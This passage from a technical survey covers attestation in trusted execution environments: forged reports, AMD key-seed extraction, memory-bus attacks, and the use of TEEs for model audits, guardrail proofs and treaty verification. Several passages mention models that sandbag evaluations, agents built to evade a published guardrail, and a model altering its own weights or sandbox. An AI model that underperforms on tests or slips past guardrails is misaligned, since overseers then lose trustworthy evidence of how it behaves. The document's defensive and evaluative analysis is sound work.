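Using a forged processor report, Chuang and colleagues also passed off a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a notebook-hosting tool and a front end for a language model without any TEE, while still passing NVIDIA's confidential computing attestation. They did not need to break the GPU's own protections, because a verifier relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to show that the GPU is attached to that machine. The forged report made software running outside a TEE appear to be running inside one.

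Better protection for attestation keys would not stop every attack. Secret, a blockchain network that processes confidential data in SGX, shares one master key among its nodes. Chuang and colleagues extracted a single node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing an attestation key.

### Forging AMD reports with software alone

AMD designed its attestation keys so that someone who breaks old firmware cannot sign reports as if it were new. Each chip contains a secret root seed. The firmware receives only a seed for its own version, which the chip calculates by repeated hashing. In simplified form:

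seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v))

The chain starts with the root seed at version 255 and runs down through the lower versions. Anyone with the seed for version 10 can calculate the seed for version 9 but not for version 11, because reversing the hash is infeasible. A verifier that requires version 11 should therefore be safe from an attacker who has broken version 10.

Someone with the root seed can calculate the seed for every firmware version. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, and could then forge reports for any version. Raising the minimum version does not stop such forgeries. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, but does not have to open the case. A cloud provider's administrators may have that control.

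AMD issued a security brief on the first stage of the attack. In April 2026, AMD told Shen and Qin that the second stage needed no action because it depended on the first, which exploits a previously disclosed vulnerability. The second stage does depend on the first, but a malicious host can reinstall the vulnerable firmware, and AMD's key design was supposed to protect customers from that. Shen and Qin tested only Milan processors, so a cautious relying party could refuse to use them.

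### Heartbeats signed with a stolen key

An attacker who can forge the attestation report that certifies a heartbeat's signing key can choose the key and send heartbeats from an ordinary server. These heartbeats arrive on time with a rising counter and a passing verdict, so the log shows no missed or failed heartbeats.

More frequent checks don't help. If each check independently has a probability d of detecting an attack, the probability that n checks detect it is:

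P = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

A check that relies entirely on forged evidence has no chance of detecting the attack, however many times it is repeated. Using a fresh nonce each time doesn't change this, because it shows only that someone with the attestation key has just replied.

One server can run many confidential virtual machines, each with its own heartbeats, so a relying party cannot infer theft just from seeing the same chip identity in two sets of heartbeats. Once someone discovers the theft, relying parties can use the log to find out which sessions depended on the stolen key, provided it includes chip identities.

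Genuine heartbeats also continue as normal if an attacker leaves the TEE running and only watches its memory bus.

### Who can accept that physical attacks are out of scope

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks. It did not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalog of security flaws) and kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

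Both companies had published these limits years before the attacks. But they rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, and many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator.

A customer of a well-guarded data center can perhaps accept this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centers. These measures protect against people carrying interposers, and the TEE protects against administrators working through software. An attack by the provider itself would probably involve several employees, any of whom might expose it. The article quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who argues that a provider has little reason to take that risk because one whistleblower could destroy its business. Her argument is reasonable, but it is less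 reassuring if a government secretly orders the provider to cooperate.

A model owner who deploys on a client's premises can hardly accept the vendors' position. The client controls the building and the host's kernel, and has as much time as it wants. A $1,000 interposer would be a trivial expense for someone trying to steal a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A contract may deter the client, but it would do so with or without a TEE.

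Users of anonymous hosts are even worse off, because they may not know whom to sue. Some blockchain networks admitted any machine with a valid attestation report. WireTap used a forged report to join Secret's test network and received a secret seed that the network gives to trusted nodes.

Adding hosts makes confidentiality worse if each one holds the same secret. With n hosts, each with an independent probability p of being compromised, the chance that at least one leaks the secret is:

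1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each host independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of 100 hosts is compromised is about 63%. The article found that every network that published a response to the attacks already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterward.

### Revoking stolen keys

Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates, which verifiers can use to reject stolen keys. To demonstrate TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues ran a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025, Intel updated its lists so that verifiers would reject the bot's reports, but warned that verifiers using an older saved list would still accept them. The sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an older list.

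Revocation works only after someone discovers the theft. Intel knew about this key because the researchers used it publicly, which a thief trying to obtain model weights would be unlikely to do.

An attacker may also steal the key long before the customer gets the machine. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that someone could steal the key from a processor, sell the processor secondhand, and use the key months or years later. Locking the server in a secure room after buying it would not help, because the attacker would already have the key.

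### Registers of known machines

Intel's certificates tie each attestation key to the chip it came from, and AMD's do the same for its chip-specific keys. A forger who extracts a key from a server at their own home can sign false measurements, but cannot make them appear to come from a different chip. A relying party that accepts only chips on a trusted register will reject the forged report if the forger's chip is not listed.

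Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses this property. In simplified form:

1. An organization reads the unique identifier of each processor it manages, after checking the manufacturer's signature on it.
2. It signs a certificate containing that identifier.
3. The relying party checks the TEE's attestation report in the usual way.
4. It also checks that the organization's certificate contains the same identifier as the report or the manufacturer's certificate.

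The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's own tests on Intel machines. The organization can also revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip manufacturer. Sakurai works for Acompany, a Japanese technology company, and compares TEE Anchor with several other ways to establish who controls a machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | The organization managing it | Relies on that organization's physical security |
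| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The machine's owner | Covers only SGX and TDX |
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) | AMD, on behalf of a registered cloud provider | Covers only SEV-SNP; intended for cloud providers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's weaknesses and a delay of about 300 to 550 milliseconds |
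| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations | Registration is expensive, partly because witnesses must verify each machine |

DCEA comes from the paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which has the same name as the alliance. Sakurai reports that Intel now ships POE with its attestation software, which should make POE easier for hosting companies to adopt.

Ordinary attestation does not prove that a machine is in a particular company's data center. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but did not sign a statement linking TDX or SEV-SNP hardware to its premises. Someone could run that firmware at home and produce an attestation report that looked as if it came from Google's cloud. Microsoft and Amazon did sign such statements, and Google was reportedly working on one.

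A register shows that an organization once vouched for a machine, but the organization still has to revoke the certificate if it sells the machine. Registers are also reliable only if nobody can attack the registered machines. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to them, but the software attack on Milan could succeed inside a locked data center and produce forged reports that carry a registered chip's identity.

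VLEK may not close this gap on Milan. Shen and Qin explain that AMD uses the chip's own attestation key to protect the delivery of the provider's key, so the security of the provider's key depends on the security of the chip's key.

A key stolen before registration causes a similar problem, because registering the chip would make the stolen key more valuable. Sakurai suggests that organizations reset a machine's attestation data when they deploy it. On Intel systems, a factory reset creates a new platform identifier, so reports made with the old key will not match an endorsement of the new identifier. A relying party that checks only Intel's certificates would still accept the old key until Intel revoked it.

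None of this helps much when a model owner distrusts the client hosting the model. The client may truthfully certify that it owns the server, but the model owner already knows that and is concerned because of it.

### Repairing the memory protection

The most direct remedy is to stop the same value from producing the same ciphertext. Early SGX did this with its tree of counters, but restoring that design on large servers would bring back the overhead that led Intel to drop it.

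Existing processors will not get this protection through an update. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine, and Sakurai considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. The weakness in current servers is therefore likely to last as long as the hardware does.

Intel recommends cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode's MACs can detect altered or relocated data but not replayed data. They do not protect against WireTap or TEE.fail, because those attacks only observe memory traffic. Intel offers the mode on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but the published Battering RAM attack on Intel hardware used a 3rd-generation Xeon.

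A simpler change would be to keep attestation keys out of main memory. Chip designers could protect a few keys on the processor without building an integrity tree for hundreds of gigabytes of data. That would make reports harder to forge, but an attacker with access to the memory bus could still target other keys, including the one that decrypts the model weights.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

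A secure enclosure is meant to keep attackers from reaching the hardware. In *Part II* of a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose one to protect systems with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) from physical tampering. These guarantees would let AI developers prove how they use their accelerators without revealing proprietary details. A dedicated processor would monitor the workload.

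The study distinguishes two kinds of enclosure:

- A tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verifying past use, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices undetected.
- A tamper-responding enclosure permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can extract its secret keys or bypass its rules.

Model owners would need the second kind, because evidence of a break-in does not recover stolen weights. The enclosure would have to contain the CPU and its memory modules as well as the accelerator, because the four attacks above target the CPU's memory. Such an enclosure would provide the physical protection that RAND's higher security levels require, if it worked against the attackers those levels are meant to stop.

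Such an enclosure makes maintenance harder, since a technician replacing a faulty part can look like an attacker. It also has to fit the server's cooling system and avoid false alarms. An operator with 10,000 accelerators would permanently lose 10 working ones a year if 1 in 1,000 triggered a false alarm.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to leading accelerator designs. Older accelerators would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Fitting enclosures to existing accelerators could be faster, but attackers might find it easier to separate the added hardware from the accelerator. The supply chain would also need extra security, because someone could tamper with the machine before the enclosure went on.

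## What attested isolation shows about a model or a service

If all six premises hold, the hardware keeps the host out, little leaks, and the attestation report is genuine, current and tied to the right connection. The user's prompt is then protected from the host. Auditors, regulators and users often also want attestation to support claims about the model, and the evidence supports some of these claims much better than others.

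| Claim | What attestation can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This code ran | The TEE loaded a program with a particular hash | Whether unmeasured settings changed what the program did |
| These weights were loaded | The program hashed the weights and got the expected value | Whether the hash covers everything that affects the model's answers |
| This safeguard was executed | The program sends every request through the safeguard | Whether the safeguard made the right decision |
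| The model behaved well | The model got a certain score on a certain test | How the model behaves outside the test |

Bicakci applies this distinction to research funding in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A funding agency may want to hide its scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may want to check that the agency used the model and rules it had announced. In Bicakci's design, a TEE signs a record linking the proposal, the model, the rules and the score. These records will be valid even if the model's scores are biased toward famous universities.

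Even the claims about code and weights require care. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that an outside audit of WhatsApp's private AI system stressed that incomplete measurements, which can omit important settings, are a source of vulnerabilities. Similarly, if software hashes the weights before compressing them, the hash does not cover the compressed model that answers prompts.

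### Benchmarks between parties who distrust each other

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for a model. A model provider doesn't want to hand its weights to an auditor, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the questions, because the provider could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a TEE as neutral ground. In simplified form:

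1. A new TEE creates a key pair and produces an attestation report containing the public key. Both parties check the report.
2. The provider encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the testing program, so that only the TEE can decrypt them.
3. The TEE runs the test and outputs a single overall result, which leaves little room for either party's secrets to leak out.
4. The TEE signs a statement containing the result and hashes of the model, questions and testing program, and publishes it in a public log.
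5. Later, a user connects to a TEE that refuses to load any model whose hash differs from the audited one. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

Step 5 provides something an ordinary audit lacks, which is evidence that the user is talking to the model the auditor tested.

The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in an AWS Nitro enclave. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic content. The enclave had no GPU and limited memory, so Schnabl and colleagues quantized the model, storing its weights less precisely to save space.

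| Result | Enclave, four CPU cores | Four CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, more precise weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it required a larger rented machine, which doubled the hourly price. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the CPU without an enclave. At the table's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about 5 times, and the GPU measurements described earlier suggest it could be much lower.

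An audit of a quantized model may not reflect how the full model behaves. The protocol lets a provider submit a quantized copy for the audit, with a signed statement that it came from the full model, and then serve the full model to users. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation, but the signed statement doesn't show that the two models behave alike. The copy answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version.

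The parties also have to trust the TEE's maker, in this case Amazon. They could repeat the audit on several makers' TEEs and believe the result from whichever one they trust, but each additional TEE would hold the secret weights and questions, so a flaw in any of them could leak both.

A genuine evaluation score can still be misleading. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that underperform on purpose when tested. Such a model has the same hash during and after the test, so attestation would not reveal the difference in its behavior.

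### A test on a proprietary model

The Llama prototype used weights that anyone can download. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first test to protect both one organization's proprietary model and another's private benchmark. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on an H100 in Google Cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a local context.

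Each party may want to hide some of its code as well as its data, which makes it hard for the other party to agree to run that code. Trask and colleagues propose letting hidden code call only functions on an approved list, such as basic arithmetic on arrays of numbers. If none of those functions can send data out of the TEE, the hidden code can't either.

The pilot fell short of this design. Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could not inspect or restrict to the list. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system builds. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report, and Google also supplied the model, the cloud and part of the uninspected code.

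Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), by Isaac, Messing and Lum, states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report supports a weaker conclusion, because AVERI had to trust Google not to misuse its roles. The prompts were still better protected than they would have been in Google's ordinary interface, where the company receives them unencrypted.

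Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights or sandbox, its hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. A launch measurement cannot detect such a change, so the TEE would also need runtime checks.

### Looking inside a model without taking its weights

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that finding hidden risks requires examining a model's internals as well as its answers. A TEE could let auditors do this while keeping the weights inside it.

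*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. A tool called vllm-lens copied the activations as each layer ran.

The post reports an overhead of 33% to 38%. It gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1 with the tool attached, but the detailed timings below seem to come from another model.

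| Software | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vLLM, with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Standard vLLM, without CUDA graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The middle row shows that the tool itself causes little of the slowdown. Replaying a CUDA graph's recorded operations skips the Python code that copies the activations, so vllm-lens has to turn graphs off. Confidential mode then adds its submission delay to each operation. In normal mode, turning graphs off also made the model take 3.6 times as long, a much larger slowdown than encryption causes. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping graphs for the layers that the auditor isn't examining.

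Tinfoil, which published the post, sells the platform that Pour Demain used, so it has an interest in calling the results good enough, but its explanation is consistent with the independent timings of GPU submissions described earlier. The larger limitation is that GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the trial showed that the method works on a very large model but not that a company would trust it with secret weights.

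Copying activations out of the TEE can also reveal the weights. For a linear layer, someone with enough pairs of inputs and outputs can solve for the weights. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what auditors export. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar system and calls the underlying confidential computing ready for production, but says the layer for evaluations still needs to be built and tested. Whether the hardware is ready depends on who hosts it, because an auditor with physical access could attack the memory.

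### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. Developers often say their AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) have one, but users usually can't verify this. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put the guardrail in a published program that runs in a TEE. The developer's private agent loads afterward, and all its inputs and outputs pass through that program. The TEE then signs a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the prompt and answer.

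The team tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro enclave. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts by searching the web.

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Answer in the content safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
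| Answer in the fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing the report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The paper gives an average overhead of 34%, which matches the two content safety rows, but the average across all four rows is 30%. The rented machine cost only $0.19 per hour, though that was 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one.

Jin and colleagues then simulated a dishonest developer. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification detected every change.

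But the guardrails themselves made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3, for example, caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and answers to the 46% it missed could still come with valid proof that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their system as proof of safety. They also warn that a malicious developer can study the published guardrail and design an agent that gets around it. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail entirely, so they suggest allowing only text instructions in the part of the agent that the developer keeps private.

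Another weakness of the experiment was that Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, as did the agent's main model, GPT-5.1. The attestation report showed that the program in the TEE sent its request to that service, but not which model the service ran. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. Running the guardrail model inside the TEE would remove this weakness but require more computing power.

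### Monitoring misuse when the operator can't read prompts

AI companies look for people using their models to plan crimes or attacks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that Google's Vertex AI keeps them for 90 days under its standard terms. If a TEE prevents an operator from reading prompts, the operator can't keep or review such logs in the usual way, so the TEE protects criminals' prompts as well as patients' questions.

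Monitoring can still happen inside the TEE. Gloria Z proposes requiring every prompt to pass through safety classifiers, models that detect signs of misuse. The system would send flagged conversations to a second private system, which would decide how to handle them under its own published rules. It could also check a user's age through a third party without learning who the user is.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a related setup in which one model, Qwen3-8B, supervised others, with a confidential virtual machine and an H100. The monitor controlled the flow of private information and did not look for misuse, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well this approach would catch criminals.

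Users also need to know what the monitor records and who receives those records. Software that copies flagged prompts to the operator could also copy all the others, and its attestation report would still be valid. The operator should therefore publish the code that handles records and include it in the measurement.

Publishing the classifier as well would let users see which prompts it flags, but it would also let criminals practice evading it. An operator could instead keep the classifier secret and publish only the code that limits its output. For example, that code might let the classifier send an account number and a one-word warning, but never the text of a conversation. Users could then see the most that the monitor can reveal, but not exactly what triggers it. This privacy would weaken the operator's investigations, since its staff could not read a suspicious conversation to check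 whether the classifier was right.

### What AI services offer now

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI while it is in use and classified attested inference in a TEE as "near-term." The hardware and cloud services exist, but Ansari found that the main providers did not offer attestation to customers who buy access to their models, and attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology.

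The study appeared in September 2026, but its evidence on providers dates from May 22 and doesn't cover Microsoft Azure. The table also includes services described elsewhere.

| Provider | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Confidential virtual machines for rent, but no attested inference through Vertex AI, its service for using Gemini and other models |
| Amazon | Nitro Enclaves for rent, but no attested inference through Bedrock, its model service |
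| OpenAI | No documented confidential inference |
| Anthropic | No documented confidential inference, although it has published design principles |
| Microsoft Azure | A confidential inference service with a public attestation policy, according to Bicakci |
| Apple, WhatsApp and Google | Private AI systems for consumers |
| Tinfoil and Phala | Attested inference from specialist companies |

A business can buy attested inference, but mostly for models with public weights. Phala's *Inférence privée*, a sales page, lists models such as Qwen3 32B at $0.12 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Phala claims that connections to its service end inside the confidential virtual machine and that the design ties their keys to attestation.

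The consumer systems, Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute, are harder for other companies to copy. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticizes both for relying on proprietary hardware and closed ecosystems. It presents an open-source alternative that runs on commercially available TEEs and tests it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Verifying AI rules between rivals

Some researchers want to use the same technology to check whether companies or countries follow rules on AI. For instance, two governments might agree not to train models above a certain size. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its models or its users' data. Unlike a cloud customer, an inspector would rely on hardware that belongs to the party being inspected.

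O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* for building verification into hardware. Chips could produce reliable reports on how much computation a company used, what data it trained on and where it deployed a model, without disclosing the underlying secrets. Governments that could see how buyers used AI chips might also feel less need to extend export controls to more countries. The report, based on a 2024 workshop, lists resistance to tampering by state-level attackers among the open problems.

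Gloria Z argues that governments could extend systems that companies have already paid to develop. Companies already build TEEs into private AI products because customers want them, and an inspector could check a server in much the same way as a customer's software does. Logs and safety checks could run inside the measured software, so enforcing rules would not require inspectors to read people's conversations.

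The same essay also raises serious doubts. A government that owns the data center has unlimited physical access, which makes it relatively easy to steal attestation keys from the memory bus. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA control the certificates behind the reports, and because all three are American, a rival government might suspect that they would certify false reports if the US government asked. Gloria Z wrote the essay as a fellow in the governance program of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

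Attestation also covers only the machines that produce reports. The host could start a second virtual machine that runs a forbidden workload, and the first one would not know. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its owner hides 1% of them:

100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ operations ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

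Hidden GPUs running at full speed would therefore reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit MIRI has proposed for a treaty, in less than four months. Inspectors could compare the reports with the building's power use and network traffic, or demand quick answers that a GPU could give only if it had the declared model in memory. Gloria Z considers most weaknesses of TEEs fixable, but sees no settled way to account for all the computing power or to remove the need to trust the chip manufacturers.

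A competing proposal would require both sides to trust only simple parts that they could take apart and examine, such as fiber splitters and one-way links, rather than a complex chip. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers. The inspector would receive only the hashes and later choose some at random. The owner would then have to supply the matching data to a sealed auditing facility on its own premises, where each side would repeat the work on its own computers and compare results.

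Random checks can be efficient because the number needed to detect a given share of false records does not grow with the size of the data center. If 1 in 1,000 records were false, 3,000 random checks would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding none of them.

This approach requires repeating a calculation exactly, which is hard because AI chips may add numbers in a different order each time, slightly changing the result. The owner might smuggle data past the recording devices by radio or through power lines, so the site would need constant physical monitoring. Nobody has yet shown that the complete system works, and, like a TEE, it could not find a secret data center.

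The objection to relying on TEEs alone is convincing for rivals, because the party with the most reason to cheat also owns the machines. Ansari likewise found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that operates the AI system itself. TEEs are better suited to checks within one country, where a regulator can inspect the building and punish a company for tampering, and may have less reason to suspect the chip manufacturer.
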